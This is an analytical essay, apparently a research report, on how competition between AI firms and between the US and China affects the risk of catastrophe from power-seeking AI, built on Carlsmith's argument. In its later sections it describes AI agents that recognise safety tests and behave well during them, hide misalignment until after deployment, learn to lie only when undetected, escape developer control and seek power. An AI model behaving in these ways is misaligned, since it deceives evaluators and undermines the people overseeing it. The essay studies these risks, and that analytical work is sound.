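| How faults show up | Trials compare patients with a control group | Tests, then investigation of every crash | Tests that the agent may recognise as tests |
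| How soon a rival can follow | Often years, because of patents and trials | Years | Weeks or months |
| Use before approval | Little outside trials | Test flights only | Wide use inside the firm |

The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do part of its safety certification work, which weakened its oversight. Oversight of AI companies could be weakened in a similar way. CNA reports that experts worry about the independence of AI evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

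### What can be put down to competition

Rivals clearly influence when AI firms launch products and what their staff work on. Altman's code red and GPT-4o's release date are hard to explain otherwise. There is also moderate evidence that competition has shortened safety tests, especially at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, though better tools explain part of the change.

There is no good public evidence that an AI firm has released a product it considered seriously dangerous and would have held back without a rival. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Investigators learned about the 737 MAX's design history only after two crashes, when Congress obtained Boeing's internal documents. No comparable set of documents about an AI launch is public.

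The cases that reach the press are also a poor sample. Employees are more likely to contact a reporter about a frantic launch than an orderly one, which makes competition look more harmful than it is on average. A firm that delays a product for safety may not disclose the delay, though it could improve its reputation by doing so. Nobody has counted how many releases went ahead on schedule with adequate tests.

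The pauses show that a firm with close rivals can stop some of its most valuable work for a few weeks. They don't show whether it could stop for a year, which is closer to the length of time Amodei thinks would make a large difference. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused in the summer after incidents involving their own models, so each would have had reason to stop regardless of what the other did. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that rivals restrain each other.

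All of these releases involved moderate dangers, such as rude chatbots and stolen data, so they are weak evidence of what a firm would do with an agent it thought could cause a catastrophe.

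## Rivalry between states

A government can order every AI firm in its country to slow down, but nobody can give that order to the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from undercutting one another on safety, though this is hard beyond a state's borders. States can sign treaties, but there is no international police force to enforce them if one state cheats.

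States also have more to lose than firms. A firm that loses a market can sell itself or make something else, but a state that comes second may fear for its independence and therefore place almost no value on second place. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to an enmity near 1, where races are most dangerous.

Governments also affect the race between their own firms. They can speed it up with money, military contracts and promises not to regulate, or slow it down with safety laws. The US government also tries to hold back Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips. Firms cite foreign competition to explain their own pace. Amodei, for example, says that the American lead over China limits how far firms can slow down.

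### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both may end up in more danger, even if neither wanted to attack. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when weapons for defence look the same as weapons for attack.

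AI probably meets Jervis's condition that offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. An agent that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and a rival cannot tell which use the country intends. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave that enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, even against an AI far more capable than people.

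The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a false estimate can drive an arms race. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The United States kept building even after satellite photographs exposed the error in 1961, and it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. In a speech that year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

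The American build-up then gave the Soviet Union a real gap to close. The Soviets sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for their weakness in long-range ones, and by about 1970 they had more long-range missiles than the United States.

Satellites could correct the false estimate because missiles are large and easy to count. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside it can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable.

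### The case for a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to become far more capable than people soon after it matches them, because it will speed up its own development. A lead of a year or two could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If an authoritarian state built such AI first, it might use it to make its rule permanent. Aschenbrenner thinks China could catch up by stealing American research and building power stations and data centres quickly.

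He also argues that racing could make AI safer. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for alignment research at the most dangerous stage, which a country only weeks ahead would not have time for. The leading country could also use its position to negotiate international safety rules. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because it agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a leader far enough ahead can be completely safe without losing the race.

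In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. President Trump expressed a similar view in September 2026, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The safety argument works only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US government would, because it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes too easily that China would let the United States pull ahead without attacking first, and would then accept American terms.

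Racing may not produce a longer lead. If China speeds up as much as the United States does, the gap stays the same and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner, with less safety research done.

### When racing pays

To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose that the United States and China each choose whether to race or to pace themselves, and that a disaster would leave both with a payoff of 0.

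| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 80 each | China 100, United States 20, if there is no disaster |
| United States races | United States 100, China 20, if there is no disaster | 30 each |

The payoff of 30 for a mutual race already accounts for the risk of disaster. For example, a race that each state has an even chance of winning might be worth 60 on average if there were no disaster, and a 50% chance that both lose everything would reduce that to 30.

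Suppose that a state racing alone has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Racing alone is then worth 90, more than the 80 from mutual pacing. If the other state races, racing too is worth 30 and holding back only 18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing.

If the risk is 30%, racing alone is worth 70, less than the 80 each state gets when both pace. A state that expects its rival to pace therefore does better by pacing too, so mutual pacing is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium, because a state that paces while its rival races gets only 14, less than it would get by racing. Mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium when the risk reaches 20%, where racing alone is also worth 80.

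A risk above 20% makes pacing possible, but each state must also be confident enough that the other will pace. The next table shows how confident a state must be for pacing to be its own best choice.

| Risk if one state races alone | Value of racing alone | Trust needed for pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 80 | Even 100% only breaks even |
| 25% | 75 | 75% |
| 30% | 70 | 62% |
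| 50% | 50 | 40% |

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind, not a prisoner's dilemma. RAND researchers titled their 2025 analysis *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the example, which dilemma applies depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how much winning adds. Two people who put the risk at 10% and 30% can recommend opposite policies even if they agree on every other number.

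The states act on their estimates of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the real risk is 30%, but the United States thinks it is 10%. The United States races, and China, which knows the real risk, then does better by racing than by accepting a payoff of 14. One government's underestimate is enough to start a race that both would regret. A state can therefore benefit from showing a rival convincing evidence of danger, because it may persuade the rival to slow down.

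The loser's payoff matters too. If the loser could count on 60 instead of 20, a state that held back at a 30% risk would get 42 against a racing rival. Joining the race would be worth 40, up from 30, because losing would be less bad. Holding back would then be the state's best choice whatever the rival did. A believable promise not to dominate the loser could therefore help as much as better safety research. But such promises are hard to believe when no authority can enforce them, especially if the winner becomes too strong to punish.

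*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The example supports this when the risk is high, but only if each government believes the danger is real and expects the other to keep its word.

### The case against a national race

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, wrote in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that the comparison with an arms race is misleading because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but somebody who fears that a neighbour will run may run first and break the ice for everyone. Whether running makes sense depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second and how the others will respond.

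Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They think racing is more dangerous than its supporters believe and that the winner would gain less, partly because spies could soon copy the winner's work. They add that the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage is an equally good reason to cooperate, since an agreement that both sides keep would also prevent either from gaining that advantage.

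Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote that earlier paper, group the dangers of racing into three kinds. The simplest is that a country may lose the race. At most one country can win, and racing may provoke a rival that turns out to be faster.

A race could also lead to war. It would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that believed it was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to make retaliation partly automatic. Two governments that cannot measure each other's AI might each believe they would win a war. If one saw the other's AI improving very rapidly, it might attack before the gap became permanent. The danger is greater because Taiwan, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

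In an AI race, unlike earlier arms races, people could lose control of the technology altogether. Racing states would have less time for alignment research, keep more secrets and find it harder to work together on safety. They might also knowingly accept more risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

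Katzke and Futerman also think that a race could undermine the liberal democracy that the winner was trying to protect, because a government with a decisive advantage over foreign powers might also have one over its own citizens.

The argument is aimed at people who already believe superintelligence would be decisive. If they are right, rivals have a strong reason to attack a country that is about to build it, and an AI that escapes control is extremely dangerous. If they are wrong, there is less reason to race. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, whose case depends on a decisive advantage, but it has less force against somebody who wants to be ahead for ordinary economic or military reasons.

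None of these arguments settles what a state should do if its rival races regardless. In the example, that state still does better by racing too, unless a mutual race is much more dangerous than assumed. If a mutual race carried a risk of 80% instead of 50%, it would be worth only 12 to each state, and a state whose rival races would do better to hold back and receive 14.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with China. Joint safety research might succeed even if arms control fails, because whoever built the technology first would know more about aligning it. The benefit is uncertain because Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model shows that making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy it sooner. An agreement between two countries would also leave others free to continue development, and a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found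 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

### Whether China is running the same race

China's official AI policy is mostly about using AI, whereas the case for racing assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. The "AI Plus" programme sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, and a cabinet meeting in October 2026 called for practical applications to drive innovation, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). An industry ministry official told a conference on the programme that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its article is better evidence of what the government wants to emphasise than of everything the government is doing.

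The Chinese government also takes some precautions. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots and have them assessed for security, although these checks mostly concern what the chatbots may say. In an AI safety framework published in September 2024, a national standards committee warned that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans. The committee published a revised version a year later. The framework shows that Chinese officials know of the danger, but it is guidance rather than law and does not force developers to delay a release.

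Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Companies can say such things to attract staff and investors, as American ones do, and these statements don't establish that the Chinese government has the same goals.

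The pace of releases is also ambiguous. DeepSeek released V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 within twelve months, matching the pace of its American competitors, but it let anyone download all four. A government that hoped to win a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its best developers give their work away, unless it saw this as a way to catch up and planned to stop once they were ahead.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. This seems the best reading of the public evidence, though that evidence would not include a secret programme.

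A country that is not racing to superintelligence may still refuse to slow down. Gao Wen, who runs a large state-backed laboratory and sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not hold it back, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian site Sia.ru. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. Those are the systems most likely to seek power, so even his position leaves room for negotiation.

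Estimates of how far China is behind disagree:

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Users' votes between two chatbots' answers (Stanford's AI Index, early 2025) | The top American model scored 1.7% higher, down from 9.3% a year earlier |
| Combined test scores (Epoch AI, 2023 to 2026) | Chinese models seven months behind on average |
| Software and cybersecurity tasks (US government, September 2025) | The best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best |
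| Chips (US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November 2026) | "Probably many years behind" |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. A user comparing two short answers may not notice a weakness that would ruin a day-long programming task. A country can have good models and poor chips, which would matter more if future progress depended mainly on computing power. Two of the estimates also come from the US government, which has a stake in the answer.

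People can use any of these gaps to argue for a race. They can say that a small gap means the United States is about to be overtaken, or that a large one means victory is within reach. Bessent said in November that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

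The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It then tightened the controls on 16 November, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

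### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states prevent a race by threatening each other's AI projects. A state close to dominance would have to expect its rivals to disrupt its work. The rivals might start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no state will start a nuclear war that would destroy it too.

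In the payoff example, the threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing alone even if racing alone carries only a 10% risk of disaster. Suppose sabotage would reduce the racing state's payoff from 90 to 60. If the state thinks the chance of sabotage is above one third, it expects less from racing alone than the 80 it would get from mutual pacing.

The rival must also be willing to carry out its threat of sabotage. If it does nothing, it expects 18. If sabotage leaves it with 60 as well, but might start a war that leaves both states with 0, it gains from sabotage as long as the chance of war is below 70%. If second place were worth 50, that limit would fall to 25%. A state that really expects to be dominated therefore has a believable threat, but for the same reason it may be ready to risk a terrible war.

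Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments currently see AI this way. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders are unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed country over something that looks like ordinary software development. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined project either. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving at an explosive rate.

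Like the pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, states can respond only to progress they can see. They can see a rival's large data centres but not its better training methods. If such methods let developers build very capable AI with less computing power, a state could make much of its progress without its rivals noticing.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Deterrence between states might give people time to work on that problem but would not solve it.

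### What governments have agreed

The US government has so far asked little of its own firms. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

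The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. A government that expects its rival to race has a reason to leave out such a limit, because in the payoff example, pacing while the rival races gives the worst result short of disaster. Audits avoid this problem because they need not slow a firm down much. They could also help with a later treaty if China trusted the auditors, though nothing in the accord provides for that.

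The United States and China held their first AI dialogue the same month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit on 23–25 September, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two countries. The American statement refers to "SI" and schedules the next exchange for "by November", while the Chinese one refers to "AI" and schedules it for "in November". Neither statement limits what any developer may build or release.

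A warning channel could still prevent a misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a break-in by agents like OpenAI's was not a deliberate attack. A warning sent within an hour of the break-in might help if the other government believed it.

By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had not publicly defined an incident either. A definition that covered only attacks on the other country's systems might exclude an agent that escaped its developer's control at home, even though a report of the escape would be a useful early warning for both countries.

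Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, also wanted to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help correct the problem in the payoff example, where one government underestimates the danger and draws the other into a race. They could also reveal how capable each side's models are, which may make both governments hesitate to share much.

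Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a person could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

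Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more, if Bessent described it correctly. However, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both governments keep to it, it addresses only the danger of accidental war. It has no effect on how quickly either country develops AI or how carefully its firms test new agents.

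No round of the dialogue took place at the summit. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. It is unclear whether that round took place as planned or what it decided. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin three days before that date, suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common requirement would directly address race pressure, because neither country's firms would gain time by skipping it.

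A broader agreement looks distant. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, but he also thinks that confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to talk. If he is right, a report that China had caught up could end the talks when they were most needed.

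### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. Such talk could hinder cooperation on safety by making people see caution as weakness and foreign researchers as enemies. It could also start a real race, because a government that hears its rival promise to win has reason to prepare for one. They suggested instead describing AI as a shared project that could benefit every country.

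The payoff example shows how words could have this effect. At a 30% risk, a state paces if it thinks its rival is at least 62% likely to pace too. Suppose China puts this chance at 70%, and American speeches about victory then lower its estimate to 55%. China now does better by racing, although neither country's technology or intentions have changed. If the United States sees China speed up, it will conclude that the speeches were right.

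In later work, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if fear of China prevents regulation. In August 2026, for instance, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

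A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. The United States and China compete over chips, markets and military technology, and they would do so even if nobody gave speeches about a race. But people who describe a race are wrong when they treat this competition as proof that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and would refuse any agreement to slow down.

The evidence that talk of a race has changed what states do is weak. Chinese leaders probably learn more about American intentions from chip controls than from speeches, because the controls cost American companies sales. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials explained a new programme by pointing to American promises to win, or if spending rose after such promises but not after new controls. The influence of such talk is easier to see in the United States. Critics of regulation, including the Trump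 administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, so the belief in a race already affects which safety rules American firms face, whether or not China shares it.

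## How much the argument for catastrophe depends on the race

None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions rivals. A race matters to his argument only by making some of the premises more or less likely.

In 2021 he gave the premises these conditional probabilities: possibility 65%, incentives 80%, alignment difficulty 40%, power-seeking 65%, disempowerment 40% and catastrophe 95%. They multiply to 5.1%, which he rounded to 5%. When he raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, he did not say which probabilities had changed, so the calculations below start from the 2021 figures.

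Those figures already allow for some competition. Carlsmith gives 65% for power-seeking partly because he expects less responsible developers to use risky agents and put pressure on others to do the same. Raising his 5% to account for a race would therefore count the same danger twice.

### What a race does to each premise

Two of the premises hardly depend on how intense the race is. One is that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, which is equally true whoever was competing beforehand. The other is that people will be able to build the agents by 2070. The race makes this slightly more likely, because rivalry attracts money and speeds up research, but progress since 2021 is a better reason to raise its probability. Raising it from 65% to 95% would increase every total below by nearly half, without changing the ratio between the totals for a strong race and a weak one.

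Carlsmith's incentives premise rests mainly on how useful planning agents are. He adds that training one may be the cheapest way to automate a task, even one that requires no planning, and that planning might emerge in a sophisticated system without anyone having wanted it. Rivals make the most difference to the argument from usefulness. A company can build a planning system from separate parts and leave some of the work, such as checking each plan, to people, but fast rivals give it a reason to remove those people. However, a cheap training method would appeal to a monopolist too, and Carlsmith already gives the premise a probability of 80%, so a race cannot raise it far.

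The alignment difficulty premise depends on how hard alignment is in principle, how much of the work developers finish in time, and how good an agent has to look before they will release it. A race can affect the last two but not the first.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people could fail at alignment even if it isn't extraordinarily hard. They would fail if it took longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. Close rivals make that time shorter. Suppose that alignment takes three years on average once such a system exists, and that developers who haven't finished have the same chance of finishing each month. They would succeed about 15% of the time if they had six months, 49%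 if they had two years, and 81% if they had five.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that he expects years of useful alignment work on weaker systems before then. He also expects long delays between developing a system and using it on a large scale, since an army would not hand its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it obtained. His point about weaker systems is good, but the delays he expects look too long for use inside AI firms, given that Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days.

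Soares also expects developers to deploy agents that don't look safe at all. In one of his scenarios, a state already has a copy of an unsafe system and is using it recklessly, so the team that built the system decides that deploying it themselves would be less risky. This is another form of the replacement argument, and Carlsmith found the scenario "pretty imaginable". If an agent openly drew up plans to kill everyone, Soares expects that the developer would retrain it until the plans no longer appeared. Carlsmith expects a much stronger reaction, at least from the heads of today's leading firms, but adds that the reaction to less blatant misbehaviour is harder to predict and that the kind of race matters.

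Of all the premises, the power-seeking premise probably depends most on the race. It requires misaligned agents to cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this might not happen. People may learn from smaller failures in time, the agents may be too limited to do so much harm, and developers have strong incentives to avoid such an expensive mistake. A race weakens all three because it leaves people less time to respond to warnings, rewards developers for giving agents longer tasks and wider access, and puts cautious developers at a greater disadvantage.

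One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team, objected to his comparison between AI and climate change. The reviewer argued that far more people can emit carbon than can build an advanced AI agent, so AI developers should find it easier to agree on restraint. This is true while only a few firms can afford to build the most capable models. But Carlsmith expects that number to grow, and in Gan's model three labs are enough for a very dangerous race.

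The disempowerment premise depends on whether people can stop agents that have started seeking power. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, pointed out to Carlsmith that a company can decide to recall a product quickly. It is less likely to do so if its customers would switch to a rival that keeps selling. Suppose three developers have agents with the same dangerous fault. If each has an independent 95% chance of withdrawing its agent, all three do so 86% of the time. If the fear of losing customers reduces each chance to 80%, all three do so only 51% of the time. The real figure could be even lower, because a developer that keeps its agent in use gives the others a reason to keep theirs.

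### The numbers

The next table compares a strong race with a weak one, in which rivals are far behind or second place is worth nearly as much as first. The last column shows how the total changes if only that premise differs and the rest keep Carlsmith's values.

| Premise | Weak race | Carlsmith (2021) | Strong race | Total if only this premise changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 65% | 5.1% |
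| Incentives | 70% | 80% | 90% | 4.5% to 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 30% | 40% | 50% | 3.9% to 6.4% |
| Power-seeking | 40% | 65% | 85% | 3.2% to 6.7% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 40% | 55% | 3.2% to 7.1% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5.1% |
| All six multiplied | 1.3% | 5.1% | 13% | |

The values for weak and strong races are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a race changes any of these probabilities, and readers who find the shifts too large or too small can substitute their own.

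If a race affected only the power-seeking premise, the total probability of catastrophe would range from about 3% to 7%, so a strong race would roughly double it. If a race affects all four premises, as in the table, the total ranges from 1.3% to 13%, a tenfold difference.

Part of that factor comes from splitting the argument into many steps and changing the probabilities of four of them. Carlsmith also gives a version with three premises, which are that people can build the agents (65%), that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones will cause a catastrophe (20%). If a race moves the second probability between 25% and 45% and the third between 15% and 30%, the total ranges from 2.4% to 8.8%, a factor of less than four. Somebody who judges the effect of a race on the whole argument, instead of premise by premise, may therefore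 estimate a smaller effect.

The race is also only one source of uncertainty. When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for his premises, the resulting probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Uncertainty about the race could explain much of this variation, but so could uncertainty about how hard alignment is.

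Thorstad, for example, objects to the argument's instrumental convergence thesis rather than to its claims about competition. The thesis is that power is useful for so many goals that capable agents will tend to seek it. If he is right that the case for this is weak, there is much less risk for a race to increase. If the probability of alignment difficulty were a tenth of that in the table, making it 3% in a weak race and 5% in a strong one, the totals would be 0.13% and 1.3%.

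Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers will find it easy in practice to select agents that don't seek power. That would have a similar effect, since a developer under pressure has little to gain from skipping an easy precaution. Both objections would be weaker if competition changed the goals agents learn, for instance if firms trained them to win customers or outwit competitors.

### Why the premises move together

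The last column of the table changes one premise at a time, which makes some of its scenarios unrealistic. In one, developers rush to release agents whose safety they doubt, yet they spend as much time on alignment research as before and withdraw failing agents just as readily. A real rival would affect all of these decisions, so the column understates the effect a race can have.

It can also make the total too low for someone who doesn't know how intense the race is. Suppose a weak race and a strong race are equally likely. Averaging the two values for each of the four premises that change gives 80%, 40%, 62.5% and 40%. The total using those averages is 4.9%, but averaging the two totals, 1.3% and 13%, gives 7.1%.

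The second answer is correct. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, which is itself evidence of a strong race. In the example, if alignment proved difficult and deployed agents had done a trillion dollars of damage, the probability of a strong race would rise from 50% to 82%, and the probability of disempowerment should then be about 50%, not 40%. Making this adjustment at every step also gives 7.1%.

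Soares makes the same criticism in general terms. He argues that if the first few premises come true, some underlying force has probably made them all true, and the later premises should then be much more likely than they seemed at the start. Carlsmith acknowledges in his report that people may not fully imagine what would follow if the earlier premises were true. He told Soares that a good version of the argument should make any such underlying force a premise of its own. His candidates included very rapid AI progress and societies' general incompetence in responding to danger, to which race intensity should be added.

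However, Carlsmith also told Soares that the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how well societies respond. A race can leave developers too little time to solve even an easy alignment problem, but it cannot make that problem unsolvable in principle.

### What remains without a race

A developer with no competitors and no prospect of any could still release a dangerous agent, even though it could test for as long as it liked and would lose no customers to a competitor if it recalled an agent.

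A developer's tests might mislead it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its agent is misaligned, and the developer believes that its tests catch 90% of misaligned agents. If the agent passes, the developer concludes that the chance of misalignment is now about 2.4%. But if half of all misaligned agents recognise the tests and behave well during them, the tests catch only 45%, and the true chance after a pass is about 12%. In the first numerical example, a firm without rivals released its agent whenever it put the chance below 4%, so it would release this one. More time would not help if the firm spent it repeating the same tests.

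Carlsmith points out that agents with long-term goals may have a reason to pass safety tests, because deployment would give them more influence. Some may misbehave only long after deployment, once their chance of success is high enough. Agents could use either tactic even if their developer had no rival.

The developer might also ignore harm to other people. The firm in that first example had no rival at the time, yet it accepted ten times as much risk as it would have if it had to bear all the damage. Generous motives can also lead developers to accept more risk. Carlsmith imagines a pandemic in which the developers know that a dangerous system could quickly design a vaccine. They would be under great pressure to use it even if no other system existed.

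Finally, the developer might be overconfident. Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers, thought that Carlsmith's account of deployment focused too much on rational costs and benefits and too little on bias. A team that has worked on an agent for years may want to believe that it is safe, and fewer outsiders may understand a monopolist's work well enough to disagree. A race probably strengthens these biases by making doubts more inconvenient, but they can arise without one.

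Removing every rival would therefore lower the total without bringing it to zero. If it reduced the four premises to 60%, 25%, 30% and 20%, below even the weak-race values, the total would still be about 0.6%, or one in 180. That would remove most of the danger in the strong-race column but still leave a very high risk of permanent disaster.

### Ways competition might make AI safer

A hurried developer may release agents while they are still weak, which has the advantage of keeping the first failures small. Carlsmith would rather have warnings early, because weaker agents are easier to stop and worse at judging when they will get caught. He quotes Garfinkel's view that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail horribly.

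Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough, because people may fix the visible behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, a developer that penalises an agent for lying may teach it to lie only when nobody will detect it. More capable agents may then produce fewer warnings because they are better at avoiding detection, and the problem will seem to have gone away.

Soares is more pessimistic. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and predicts that governments will not even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He notes that only a handful of academics defend those experiments, while AI has much richer defenders. He also thinks that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale may never come. Carlsmith finds the pandemic comparison fairly compelling, but replies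 that the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had a large effect on nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres.

The pauses of 2026 partly support Carlsmith, since firms did stop some of their work after incidents that killed nobody, but the pauses lasted only days or weeks. To offset a strong race and bring the total back to Carlsmith's 5%, early failures would have to reduce the probability of the disempowerment premise from 55% to about 22%, with the other strong-race values unchanged.

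Competitors may also expose one another's faults. A firm gains customers by showing that a rival's agent leaks data, and it has the skill to find such leaks. A monopolist's faults might stay hidden for longer. But a rival can test only the models it has access to, which usually excludes those in internal use, and it has little reason to publicise a fault that its own agent shares. If every leading agent might seek power, a firm that says so hurts its own sales too. Competition is therefore better at exposing leaks and errors than the power-seeking that Carlsmith describes.

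A different argument for competition is that no single developer or agent would be in control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later made the case for a national race, argued in his review of Carlsmith's report that people should find it fairly easy to correct misaligned agents unless AI improves explosively or the agents jointly deceive everyone for a long time. In his view, power would be spread among many actors with good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems.

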